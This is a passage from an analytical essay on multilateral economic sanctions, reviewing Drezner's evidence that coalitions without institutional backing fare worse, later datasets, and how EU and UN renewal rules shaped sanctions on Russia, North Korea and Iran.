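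The regression also controls for the sanctions' cost to the target, so it compares how much a target concedes to a coalition and to a single state when both do it the same economic harm. This comparison is somewhat artificial, because doing more harm is one of the main reasons for having partners. In a separate regression, Drezner found that each step of cooperation raised the target's cost by 0.735 percent of national product. Each percentage point of cost adds 0.206 to the concession score, so a step of cooperation adds about 0.15 by raising the target's cost. The table gives scores relative to acting alone without backing, first with the target's costs held fixed and then with this gain included.

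| Cooperation | Ad hoc, costs fixed | Institution, costs fixed | Ad hoc, added costs included | Institution, added costs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 | −0.44 | −0.01 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 | −0.89 | +0.46 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 | −1.33 | +0.94 |

These are large differences. If a leader acting alone had a 40 percent chance of winning a concession of a given size, significant cooperation would lower that chance to about 2 percent without an institution and raise it to 59 percent with one, with costs held fixed. With the added costs included, the figures become 6 and 75 percent.

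Drezner concludes that seeking partners is a gamble, because a leader that recruits them but fails to win an organization's backing ends up worse off than when it started. In the example, a leader that couldn't go back to acting alone would need about a two-in-three chance of winning that backing to make the attempt worthwhile, or about one in two once the added costs are counted. If it could expect only minor cooperation, it would do no better with backing than on its own.

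The finding that ad hoc cooperation does harm is the firmer of the two results. With costs held fixed, the 95 percent interval for each step, which we calculated from Drezner's t-statistic, runs from −1.01 to −0.18 and so excludes zero. When we include the added costs, the estimate shrinks to −0.44 a step and the result becomes borderline, with a t-statistic of roughly −1.9 if we treat the two regressions as independent.

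The advantage of an institutional coalition over acting alone is much less certain. The +0.48 is the sum of several estimates, and one of them, the −1.396 for the institution, is far from significant. Drezner gives no margin of error for the sum, and it can't be calculated from the separate margins alone because the estimates are correlated. The figure also depends on how he measures the outcome. When he used a simpler four-point scale of whether the target met the demand, the coefficients imply that an ad hoc coalition with significant cooperation scores 1.67 below acting alone, much as before, but an institutional one scores only 0.17 above it.

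The interaction of +0.915 is significant, which is reasonable evidence that partners are more useful with an institution than without one. But it only compares two kinds of coalition, so it doesn't establish that a coalition with an institution does better than a determined state acting alone.

The few episodes with significant cooperation include coalitions with and without an institution, so each figure for large coalitions rests on only a handful of cases. The model's estimates for them therefore depend on the assumption that every step of cooperation has the same effect. For some tests, Drezner also dropped disputes ended by regular military force, on the ground that they don't show whether sanctions worked. This is reasonable, but it probably excludes the embargo on Iraq, where the target defied the broadest institutional coalition of the period.

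### Whether partners actually left

These regressions don't measure whether partners left a coalition. Drezner notes that the cooperation score measures what governments committed to at the start. A coalition can therefore get the same score whether it lasted ten years or collapsed in ten weeks, as the generous rating for the grain embargo shows. He infers backsliding from the poor results of ad hoc coalitions and from the failure of the other explanations he tested.

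The scoring of cooperation raises another problem. Of the 49 episodes with any cooperation, 24 had only minor cooperation, meaning verbal support and perhaps some token restraint. Partners that have hardly imposed any sanctions have little to backslide from, and a target gains nothing by waiting for them to leave. Yet the model gives the step from no cooperation to minor cooperation the same value as every other step, −0.59. If the damage does begin at that step, something other than collapse probably causes it, such as leaders asking for sympathy when they already expect to fail.

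If institutions keep coalitions from collapsing, sanctions should last longer with institutional support. Drezner's regression on the length of 112 episodes suggests that this support makes them about 60 percent longer, but the interval runs from a third shorter to almost four times as long. Cooperation had practically no effect. He did not include an interaction between institutional support and cooperation, so the regression can't show whether ad hoc coalitions ended early. It also uses a single length for each episode, which would not change even if all the partners left and only the leader kept its sanctions in place.

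Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2023), a statistical study of how sanctions end, points out that the most effective sanctions tend to end soonest because the target gives in. An institution could therefore shorten successful sanctions and prolong failing ones, and the average duration might hardly change. A proper test has to distinguish sanctions that ended because the target complied from those that ended because a sender gave up.

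Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, found that a sender was more likely to capitulate after its own leadership changed, or when it was politically aligned with the target. This supports Drezner's view that domestic politics can undo a commitment. But a new government may lift sanctions for its own reasons while all its partners keep theirs. To support the claim that coalitions collapse in a cascade, researchers would have to show that one sender's departure makes the next more likely.

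The 2023 study is less helpful here because it also lacks data on whether senders gave up. It covers 539 sanctions that began between 1994 and 2018, and counts any that ended in failure as sender capitulation. It would therefore put a coalition that stayed together to the end without changing the target's behavior in the same category as one whose members deserted.

Attia and Grauvogel's *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* describes a better source, a dataset of 399 cases from 1990 to 2018 with a separate case for each sender when several sanction the same target. Researchers could use it to check, for example, whether the European Union tends to ease its measures after the United States does. But it includes only sanctions by the United States, the EU, the UN and regional organizations, so it would omit a state like Argentina, which joined on its own and left within weeks.

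### Which campaigns win backing

If organizations mostly back coalitions that are already determined, Drezner's pattern could appear even if the backing had no effect. Suppose 20 coalitions have determined members and 20 have lukewarm ones. The determined coalitions succeed 60 percent of the time and the lukewarm ones 20 percent, with or without an organization's backing. If organizations back 15 of the determined coalitions and 5 of the lukewarm ones, 10 of the 20 backed coalitions succeed, compared with 6 of the 20 ad hoc ones. If states acting alone succeed 40 percent of the time, ad hoc coalitions will seem to do worse than a single state and institutional ones better, as in Drezner's pattern.

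Drezner's controls include outside help for the target, the lead country's own costs and whether the United States led the campaign, but these measure the partners' determination only indirectly, if at all.

The bias could also run the other way. Jeong (2023), in *Sanctions-Busting, Material Power, and Institutional Support for Economic Sanctions*, studied 1,038 sanctions episodes between 1951 and 2005 to see when leaders seek institutional backing. The results supported his expectation that leaders want it when a rival of theirs is allied with the target and may step in to trade with it. They also showed that whether leaders get the backing depends partly on their material power.

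The two findings point to opposite biases in Drezner's estimate. If leaders turn to organizations when they expect sanctions busting, institutional coalitions face harder cases, and his figures understate the effect of institutional backing. If mainly powerful states can obtain that backing, his figures overstate its effect by including the effect of those states' power. His control for American leadership captures some of that power, but it does not distinguish Britain from Nepal. The regression also controls for outside help to the target, but only for help that arrived, and a target that merely expected help from a powerful ally might resist just as firmly.

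In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens studies when targets retaliate with sanctions of their own. He accepts that an organization's support is not randomly assigned and tries to correct for this. One of his models jointly estimates who obtains support and who suffers retaliation, so that unmeasured factors can affect both. In that model, support was still associated with less retaliation. In his main results, senders with economies less than a third the size of the target's faced a 12.2 percent chance of retaliation without support and 1.7 percent with it.

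Mertens also found that senders were more likely to get support when they were weak relative to their target. This appears to contradict Jeong, but he replies that Jeong measured absolute power. A state may need a fairly large economy to win an organization's support, and then need that support most against an even larger opponent. Canada and Mexico were in that position in 2015, when the World Trade Organization authorized them to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions on the United States, which did not retaliate.

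If weaker senders do get more support, that counts against the suspicion that institutional coalitions do well merely because strong states lead them. But Mertens's results don't confirm Drezner's, because a target can refrain from retaliating and still refuse to concede. Researchers could apply Mertens's method to concessions.

The comparison with unilateral sanctions is also affected by selection, because leaders choose whether to form a coalition. Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, treats this choice as a trade-off between the extra pressure that partners bring and the concessions needed to win them over. Those concessions are larger when governments disagree more about foreign policy. Unilateral sanctions have no partner to study, so Wei used a matching method to identify the most suitable available partner. Leaders were more likely to form a coalition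 when a potential partner's preferences were close to their own. The pressure the partner could add seemed to matter less.

This creates two problems for Drezner. If leaders act alone partly because they don't need partners, unilateral sanctions will look good for reasons unrelated to their durability. And if leaders mostly recruit governments that already agree with them, the commitments in an ad hoc coalition may be firmer than he supposes. Neither problem is conclusive, since a partner can share the leader's general outlook and still have exporters who want to trade with the target.

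According to Walentek's survey of the field, Drezner argued in a 2003 article that coalitions are so hard to organize that governments attempt them only over critical issues, where the target is also least willing to yield. This selection argument resembles the hard-disputes explanation he had rejected in 2000, and it would explain the weak record of coalitions even if no partner left.

The sanctions researcher Bryan Early wrote in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that the original thesis had held up quite well. Results from retests on the larger TIES dataset are more mixed, since multilateral sanctions do better there on average than unilateral ones.

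Ideally, we would compare equally determined coalitions, some of which failed to get an institution's backing by chance. UN Security Council vetoes allow only an imperfect comparison. One state can block a mandate however committed the others are, but a state that vetoes sanctions will often help the target too, which can itself weaken the coalition. The Soviet Union, for instance, could have vetoed UN sanctions over its invasion of Afghanistan, and it also had the money to pay Argentina a premium for grain.

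## Whether coalitions without an institution water down their demands

Drezner inferred from the poor results of ad hoc coalitions that they collapse. But a coalition can also do badly without losing a member. It may ask the target for less than the leader wanted (*dilution of demands*) or impose weaker sanctions than the leader wanted (*dilution of measures*), as when the European Community exempted existing contracts from its ban on Argentine imports.

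A coalition can last for years after watering down its demands. COCOM cut its list of controlled goods by almost half in 1954 and survived for another four decades, perhaps partly because its members found the shorter list easier to accept.

A target is less likely to concede if the coalition weakens its sanctions, but more likely to if the coalition softens its demand. Suppose that sanctions would cost the target 6 percent of a year's income in total and giving in would cost it 8 percent, so it holds out. If the coalition weakens the sanctions until they cost only 3 percent, the target has even more reason to hold out. If the coalition instead keeps the sanctions as they were and softens its demand until giving in costs only 5 percent, the target concedes. Researchers then record a success, though the coalition's leader has won less than it wanted.

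Dilution does not explain Drezner's results well. Governments do weaken their measures, and Walentek cites research by Elena McLean and Taehee Whang, who found that exporters seem able to win exceptions that protect their trade. But in Drezner's data, ad hoc coalitions with significant cooperation cost the target about three times as much as a leader acting alone, so weak measures were probably not the main problem. Softer demands are easier to meet, so they should have made these coalitions look more successful. It is still unclear why they achieved less than a leader acting alone despite doing more harm.

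### Why several demands are harder than one

Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan addressed this question in a 2002 article using a *spatial* model, in which each possible demand is a point on a line or a map and a government prefers points closer to its own ideal. As Walentek summarises their argument, a coalition with a single demand should do better than a state acting alone. A coalition with several demands should do better only if it works through an international organization, and otherwise it may do worse.

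Suppose three senders want a target to cut back its missile programme, on a scale from 0 (a token cut) to 4 (dismantling it). A's ideal demand is 0, B's is 4 and C's is 2. If they decide by majority vote, they settle on 2, because A and C would vote down anything higher, and B and C anything lower. The demand is diluted, since B gets only half of what it wanted, but it is stable because the target can't split the coalition by proposing a different number.

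Now suppose the senders also make a demand about human rights, on a similar scale. A wants only token steps on both issues, so its ideal is (0, 0). B still cares only about missiles, and its ideal is (4, 0). C wants moderate missile cuts and large improvements in human rights, so its ideal is (2, 3). The table shows how far each sender's ideal is from three possible packages of demands. Each sender prefers packages closer to its ideal.

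| Sender and its ideal | Package X (3, 1.5) | Package Y (1, 1.6) | Package Z (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | 3.35 | 1.89 | 1.50 |
| B (4, 0) | 1.80 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| C (2, 3) | 1.80 | 1.72 | 3.04 |

Members A and C prefer package Y to package X, A and B prefer Z to Y, and B and C prefer X to Z. Whichever package the coalition adopts, two of its three members prefer another.

The target can exploit this. If the coalition demands X, the target offers Y, which requires much smaller missile cuts, and A and C want to accept. Once the coalition has moved to Y, the target offers Z, which drops human rights altogether, and A and B want to accept it. B and C can then try to restore X, and the argument starts again. The target may never intend to carry out any of the packages, since each round of offers gives it more time.

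The pattern in the three packages is common. Richard McKelvey, whose 1979 paper Bapat and Morgan cite, showed that when a majority decides on two or more issues at once, a series of votes can nearly always lead from any package to any other. The exceptions require the members' most preferred packages to balance in an unusual way.

### How an institution could fix the agenda

An institution can end the cycle by restricting what members may propose and when. One such rule, which Kenneth Shepsle analysed in 1979, is to decide each issue separately. In the example, a majority would set the missile demand at 2 and the human rights demand at 0, and no majority would want to change either number on its own. The coalition's demand would then be stable but not strong, because C's human rights demand would be gone.

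Another rule is to vote on packages in a fixed order and not reopen the result. If members first choose between Y and Z, Z wins and then loses to X. Starting with X and Y leads to Z, and starting with X and Z leads to Y. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the demand, so a leading sender has good reason to want control of the agenda.

The UN Security Council's agenda is nearly fixed, because its demands stand until it adopts a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. This makes it harder for a target to divide the coalition with a partial offer, such as Iraq's over Kuwait in late 1990, but it also makes it harder for the coalition to accept a worthwhile one.

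The weak point of the spatial argument is that it assumes majority rule. Ad hoc coalitions don't usually vote, and a majority can't bind a government that disagrees. If every member must consent to a change, there is no cycle. A coalition that began with X would keep it because B would block both alternatives, and one that began with Z would keep it because A would block them. The argument fits better when the leader can do without some of its partners and keeps changing the demand to suit whichever it needs at the time.

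The distance between members' preferences also matters. Wei found that leaders tend to form coalitions when a potential partner's preferences are close to their own. If A, B and C had nearly the same ideals, they might still disagree over details but would have little reason to hold out for one package over another.

### Who profits inside the target

Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, explain the weak record of coalitions differently. They expect multilateral sanctions to worsen the target's terms of trade more than unilateral ones do, but observe that multilateral sanctions often achieve less politically. They use *public choice* theory, which explains government policy by the competition among interest groups. On this view, the political effect of sanctions depends on which groups in the target gain or lose influence, which the total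 economic damage may predict poorly.

Sanctions make imports scarce, so anyone who still has some to sell can charge a premium, which economists call a *rent*. If the target's government decides who may import or smuggle, it can direct the rents to its supporters.

The invented two-supplier market shows how a second sender could make this worse. The price is 100 minus the quantity sold, and each unit costs either state 10 to make. Suppose the target's government lets its allies smuggle in 20 units at a cost of 30 each. If one state sanctions and the other trades freely, the other state ships 35 units, the price is 45 and the smugglers earn 300. If both states sanction, the price rises to 80 and the smugglers earn 1,000. The second state's sanctions leave ordinary buyers much worse off and more than triple the earnings of the people the government depends on.

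This could happen even in a coalition that never loses a member or softens a demand, but it depends on who controls the scarce goods. If the smugglers belonged to the opposition, the second sender would be strengthening the government's rivals. Either way, an institution wouldn't help much unless it had inspectors who could stop the smuggling. In the spatial argument, by contrast, an institution can help just by keeping the demands fixed.

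### Tests on the newer data

Bapat and Morgan found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones in the first version of the TIES dataset, which covers 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. They were testing three explanations for the poor record that coalitions were thought to have. According to Walentek, multilateral sanctions did especially well in disputes over security.

Their results still supported the spatial argument. Coalitions did best when they had one issue, or several and worked through an institution. But Walentek points out that few cases were multilateral sanctions over several issues, so coding errors could explain why these did badly. The first version of TIES also limited how many issues coders could list per case, as Morgan and colleagues explain, which makes some errors more likely.

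Sanctions can also fail when the dispute centres on one issue and the coalition has an institution. In October 2006 the Security Council voted unanimously to impose sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, said that Russian and Chinese participation made the sanctions more powerful and credible. North Korea still tested another nuclear weapon in 2009. Walentek notes that China had a poor record of enforcing the sanctions, and a fixed agenda doesn't correct poor enforcement.

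In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2013), Bapat and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the choice of control variables. They ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors that earlier studies had linked to success, 262,143 in all. They did this for threats, for imposed sanctions and for both together.

Heavy costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution raised the chance of success at every stage, almost regardless of what else was in the model. Having more than one sender had no systematic effect, since its coefficient was usually insignificant and could be positive or negative. The higher success rate of coalitions in TIES may therefore come largely from things that tend to go with coalitions, such as institutional backing, and less from the number of senders.

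Bapat and colleagues did not test the spatial argument, which concerns several senders pursuing several issues without an institution, and they list that combination as a subject for future work. They did find that having several issues tended to make threats less successful and imposed sanctions more successful, though neither result was significant in every model. The spatial argument doesn't predict these opposite effects. The second result may arise because a target facing several demands can satisfy one and ignore the rest, which they count as a success.

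In Walentek's sample of 145 threats made through an institution, coalitions succeeded 58 percent of the time and single senders 44 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from his counts, runs from 4 percentage points in favour of single senders to 31 in favour of coalitions. So it is unclear whether having more senders helps when an institution is already involved.

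Only 26 of those 145 threats concerned more than one issue, but their odds of being multilateral were about 11 times as high as those of the other threats. The interval is very wide (about 2 to 70), though even twice the odds would be a sizeable difference. Perhaps leaders win partners by adding the partners' demands to the list, which is nearly the opposite of dilution. Or the most serious disputes may involve more issues and attract more senders.

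Morgan and colleagues found a 20-point gap between coalitions and single senders in the updated TIES data. This gap is clearer, with an interval of 13 to 26 points. In a later count, limited to the 1,325 cases with a clear leading sender, the figures are 56 percent for multilateral sanctions and 35 percent for unilateral ones.

These rates don't control for other factors. They also can't show whether coalitions asked for less, because TIES records what the senders demanded together, not what the leader would have demanded alone. Dilution could explain some of the 20 points.

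### Why the datasets disagree

TIES includes threats of sanctions, which the older Hufbauer-Schott-Elliott data mostly leave out. Under a broad definition of success that counts negotiated settlements, 262 of the 576 successes in TIES came before any sanctions began.

Leaving out cases in which the threat alone worked can reverse a comparison between institutions and single states. Suppose an institution backs 100 threats. Fifty targets give in at once, and 15 of the other 50 give in after sanctions begin. Single states make another 100 threats. Twenty targets give in at once, and 32 of the other 80 give in after sanctions begin. The threats with institutional backing succeeded more often, in 65 cases compared with 52. But a researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 30 percent with an institution and 40 percent for single states.

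This can't be the whole explanation, because Bapat and colleagues found that institutions helped even among imposed sanctions. The two datasets also cover different disputes. TIES includes trade disputes, and its researchers looked for cases that had attracted little publicity. The average case in TIES lasts 2.4 years, compared with 6.4 in the older data. Morgan and colleagues argue that early studies favoured prominent cases, which were often prominent because they had dragged on without success.

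The datasets also define coalitions differently. The older data include a graded measure of cooperation, while TIES counts any case with more than one sender as multilateral. TIES sometimes treats the European Union as a single sender, so a measure that all its members adopted could count as unilateral. When several states sanction the same target, coders decide whether to record one case or several based partly on whether the states made identical demands. Senders that couldn't agree on their demands might therefore appear as separate unilateral cases, which would remove some of the least coherent coalitions from the multilateral total.

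The period also matters. According to figures that Cato Unbound published for 1914 to 2014, American sanctions without partners succeeded in 10 of 19 cases before 1970 but only 11 of 54 after that. American sanctions with partners succeeded in 7 of 17 cases before 1970 and 25 of 57 after. By these figures, the United States did somewhat better alone in the earlier period, though on very few cases, and much better with partners in the later one. Drezner's cases run from 1914 to 1990, so they give more weight to the years when acting alone worked well, while most TIES cases are more recent.

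## Which institutions bind their members

Most studies of collapse and dilution record only whether an institution took part, so they treat the Arab League and the UN alike. Bryan Early and Robert Spice compared five organizations in a 2015 article and found that only the smaller ones kept their members from undercutting sanctions.

### Five organizations compared

Early and Spice examined which third countries became *trade-based sanctions busters* in 164 sanctions episodes from 1950 to 2002. Early explains in *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that these are countries that sharply increase their trade with a target after others have sanctioned it, not countries that merely keep trading as before. In a related 2011 study, Early used a 5 percent cutoff and a three-year running average, according to the lecture notes *Chapter 6 Sanctions Enforcement*.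 The notes ask what justifies 5 percent and whether another cutoff would change the results.

Early summarised the comparison in an essay for Cato Unbound. The table adds each organization's membership at the end of the period.

| Organization | Members in 2002 | Did its sanctions restrain members from busting? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15 | Yes |
| Arab League | 22 | Yes |
| Organization of American States | 35 | No evidence |
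| Organization of African Unity | 53 | No evidence |
| United Nations | 191 | No evidence |

The essay gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The contrast was sharpest for the EU, whose members were especially likely to become sanctions busters when the organization stayed out of a campaign. Several did so with Iran, and Early thinks American sanctions on the country began to hurt badly only once the EU joined.

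He offers several reasons why size should matter. A large organization has too many members to watch, and too many that could profit from busting sanctions to compensate them all. The members of a small one are also more likely to agree about the target. But members that agree would probably comply even if the organization did nothing, so this last reason is a rival explanation. EU sanctions need every government's consent, whereas nine votes in the 15-member Security Council can bind all 193 UN members, most of which had no say. The EU's better record may therefore owe as much to its voting rule as to its size.

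Five organizations are also too few to isolate the effect of size. If two of the five restrained their members for some unrelated reason, they would still have a one-in-ten chance of being the two smallest. The Organization of American States had only 13 more members than the Arab League, which seems a small gap to explain such different results.

The organizations differ in legal force. An EU sanctions regulation applies directly to companies in every member state, and national courts can enforce it. A UN mandate binds governments, which must apply it through their own laws, but no court can force them to do so.

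Regional organizations also sanction different kinds of target. *Piling on* (von Borzyskowski and Portela 2016) found that the EU mainly sanctions non-members, while other regional bodies mostly suspend their own members. A sanctioned member has neighbours in the organization that depend on its trade and may sympathise with its government. This could explain the poor result for the Organization of American States, which sanctioned Cuba in the 1960s. It fits the African case less well, because the best-known target there, South Africa, was not a member at the time, though several members relied heavily on its trade.

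The UN result is also ambiguous because a UN embargo usually removes more of the target's suppliers than a single country's sanctions do, which lets the remaining sellers charge more. If the mandate restrained some members while the higher prices tempted others to sell, the two effects could cancel out, and a study would find no effect.

Golub (2020) points out in *Improving analyses of sanctions busting* that allies often trade more with each other in normal times, so a study has to compare the effect of an alliance under sanctions with its ordinary effect. When he did this for American sanctions between 1950 and 2006, some of the central findings of earlier studies changed significantly. His criticisms concern Early's work from 2009 and 2012, not the article with Spice, but the same problem could arise there because members of an organization may also trade more with each other in normal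 times.

Even so, the comparison seriously weakens the idea that any institution can hold a coalition together. The benefit Drezner found may have come from only some of the organizations. The comparison does less to weaken his theory, which is mainly about governments that openly drop their sanctions. A UN mandate might deter a government from doing that even if its traders keep selling to the target.

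### What happens if members can't agree

A small organization can still bind its members poorly if its sanctions keep expiring. Under a *default of lapse*, sanctions end on a set date unless members renew them, so supporters must win a new decision to keep them. Under a *default of continuation*, sanctions stay in place until members lift them, so opponents must win a decision to end them.

Whether sanctions lapse or continue by default matters most when a single member can block a decision. Suppose 26 of 27 governments want to keep an embargo and one wants to end it. If the embargo lapses unless members renew it, that one government can end it by refusing to renew. If the embargo continues until members agree to lift it, one government cannot end it alone, but one that wants to keep it can stop the other 26 from lifting it.

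These rules differ even within the same organization:

| Measure | If members do nothing | Decision needed to change that | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sanctions on Russian people and companies | They end on a set date | Unanimous renewal | Any member ready to let them end |
| EU freeze on Russian central-bank assets, since December 2025 | It continues | Majority vote to end it | Members that want the freeze |
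| UN sanctions on North Korea | They continue | Nine votes and no veto to lift them | Any permanent member that wants them |
| UN expert panel on North Korea | It closed in April 2024 | Nine votes and no veto to renew it | Any permanent member that opposed it |
| UN sanctions on Iran, after a formal complaint | They return in 30 days | Nine votes and no veto to keep them off | Any permanent member that wants them back |

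The length of each renewal matters too. If each of 27 governments has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing at any renewal, the chance that all of them agree is 58 percent. The chance of getting through three years without a refusal is only about 4 percent with half-yearly renewals and 19 percent with yearly ones. The real risk of a refusal is probably lower, because the same governments tend to object. A refusal also usually starts a negotiation in which the other members make large concessions to win consent, but it rarely ends the sanctions.

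Sanctions should sometimes expire. The UN embargo on Iraq had no end date, so the United States and Britain could prevent the Council from lifting it throughout the 1990s, and governments that had lost patience complied less. The Council later put time limits on several new sanctions, including its 2000 arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. An end date can also help recruit reluctant partners, as it probably did in 1982, when the European Community initially banned Argentine imports for only a month.

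### The EU's Russia sanctions

Until 2026 the EU renewed its main economic sanctions on Russia every six months, and each renewal needed unanimity. Member states renewed them more than twenty times, including several times after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This record suggests that a government is quite reluctant to be the one that ends a common policy.

Member governments are less reluctant to demand concessions in return for their consent. In January 2025 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up the renewal of the EU's sanctions on Russia until the European Commission made a statement on protecting energy supplies. In March his government wanted several names removed from the separate list of sanctioned people and companies. The member governments, voting in the Council of the EU, dropped four living people, including a sister of the metals magnate Alisher Usmanov.

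The other members had more to lose from a Hungarian veto over Russia's central-bank reserves. About €210 billion of these were in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze had to be renewed every six months, and one refusal could have released the money. On 12 December 2025 the Council therefore used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency clause for severe economic difficulties, to ban the money's return to Russia. Decisions under this clause need only a *qualified majority*, meaning 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The ban passed although Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

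The Council kept the same members and the same measure, changing only the voting rule and the default. This worked because the treaties contained an alternative, Article 122, and the other governments were willing to stretch it. Orbán called the move unlawful. Article 122 is an unusual basis for what is largely foreign policy, and members that value their own vetoes may not want it used often.

Hungary changed government in 2026, and in June EU leaders agreed to renew the economic sanctions on Russia for 12 months. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) describes the old half-yearly votes as an opportunity for blackmail. The sanctions now run until 31 July 2027, according to a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (EEAS, 2026).

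The problem went beyond Hungary. That September, Slovakia blocked a 12-month renewal of the individual listings, as Machová (2026) reported in *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko*. Slovakia wanted Usmanov taken off the list, and France supported this. Zoria (2026), in *EU sanctions rollover stalls over Russian oligarch Usmanov*, noted that without a deal every restriction on the list would expire automatically. Ambassadors could not agree on a six-month renewal either, and on 14 September they postponed the deadline by a week, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026).

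Latvia held the opposite view. After the previous renewal, in March, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Latvia had opposed all politically motivated removals (*EU Member States agree to extend sanctions against Russia*, 2026). The Council still let two living people's listings expire (EEAS, 2026). Like every member, Latvia had a veto in September, but only over the whole renewal, and using it would have ended the sanctions on Usmanov and everyone else on the list. If listings had continued unless all members agreed to end them, Latvia alone could have kept him on the list.

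On 22 September, EU members agreed to remove Usmanov and the businessman Mikhail Fridman from the list and to extend the other listings for 36 months instead of six. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) attributes the removals to requests from France and Luxembourg. According to Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026), Latvia and Estonia abstained, which does not block a unanimous EU decision, and the three Baltic states put both men on their national lists.

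The sequence resembles the Community's renewal of its Argentine ban in May 1982, when a one-week extension and a concession led to a much longer commitment. Whether the 2026 concession was worth making depends on how much two names matter on a list of well over two thousand. The EU gained three years without a renewal vote, and it had also lost names in the previous half-yearly votes. But every government also learned that holding out works, and the list comes up for renewal again in September 2029.

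### When the target's friends have a veto

The EU's unanimity rule gives leverage to governments within the sanctions coalition, while a Security Council veto may belong to an ally of the target or a country that buys from it.

The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that investigated violations needed its mandate renewed every year. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it on 28 March 2024, so the panel closed at the end of April. It had been looking into reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine.

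Russia had also wanted an end date for the sanctions but could not get one. Its veto was enough to close the panel because the panel's mandate would expire unless the Council renewed it. The sanctions had no expiry date, so Russia needed nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France to lift or limit them. As a result, North Korea remained under sanctions that the UN no longer had experts to monitor.

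In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to monitor sanctions on North Korea from outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which no member had any reason to suppress. But the members were already enforcing the sanctions. The team can embarrass Russia and give other governments evidence for sanctions of their own, but it has no UN mandate that would oblige anyone to answer its questions.

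The team is one of many informal arrangements that do jobs once left to formal organizations. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) describe how scholars saw governments turn to smaller, more flexible bodies in the early 2000s. They also note that formal status with a UN affiliation has benefits, including making it easier to deal with the staff of other organizations. A group formed to get around a UN veto must work without that affiliation.

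The Council had ensured that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Its Resolution 2231 of 2015 ended earlier sanctions as part of a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions off. Otherwise they would return, a procedure known as *snapback*. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing further relief, and Russia and China could not stop it.

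Britain, France and Germany complained to the UN Security Council about Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, so no one had to veto it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments had not followed the deal's dispute procedure and that the sanctions therefore had no legal force. China buys most of Iran's oil, so its refusal matters far more than that of an ordinary UN member. The EU did restore its own sanctions within a day or two. Snapback worked as a rule for making decisions, but most of the governments that obeyed it had wanted it to succeed.

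The United States had tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a party to the deal and had no right to complain. The United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, and almost everyone ignored it. The text of the resolution was the same in 2025, but this time the complaint came from governments that others accepted as parties to the deal. This suggests that an automatic rule still depends on members agreeing that someone has triggered it properly.

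### Choosing a forum

A leader that expects to lose in one organization can take its case to another, a practice called *forum shopping*. The United States did this in 1999, when it relied on NATO's approval to bomb Serbia. NATO decides by consensus, but Russia was not a member and could not veto the bombing there, and the allies stayed united.

NATO's approval had less effect on countries outside the alliance. During the bombing, the EU banned oil sales to Yugoslavia, and NATO planned to search ships that might be delivering oil. France questioned whether the alliance could lawfully stop other countries' ships by force without UN authority, and Russia said it would keep supplying oil. Acting through NATO had allowed the allies to avoid a Russian veto, but it gave them no authority over Russian trade.

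Because Russia's veto paralysed the Security Council after the 2022 invasion, Ukraine and its supporters appealed to every international institution available, according to *Outcasting the Aggressor*. Many of the resulting measures restricted Russia's participation in the organizations themselves. These restrictions hurt Russia's standing, but they don't prevent anyone from buying its oil.

Leaders can use more than one forum. Von Borzyskowski and Portela found that 66 percent of sanctions cases between 1980 and 2014 had more than one sender acting against the same target for the same reason. When Syria's government attacked protesters in 2011, the EU, the United States, the Arab League and two Islamic organizations eventually took measures against it. The study counts such overlap as cooperation even if nobody coordinated it, so it doesn't show how often leaders planned it.

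Early concludes that governments wanting effective sanctions should seek the EU's support rather than the UN's. That is reasonable advice if the likely busters are in the EU, but in other cases a wider organization could prevent more busting even with weaker discipline. Suppose each of 190 countries had a 3 percent chance of becoming a buster. On average, 5.7 would. An organization of 27 that stopped all its members would reduce that to 4.9, while an organization of all 190 that lowered each member's chance to 2 percent would reduce it to 3.8. Early and Spice found no sign that the UN achieves even this much, but the example shows why discipline inside an organization is a poor guide to how much trade will leak overall.

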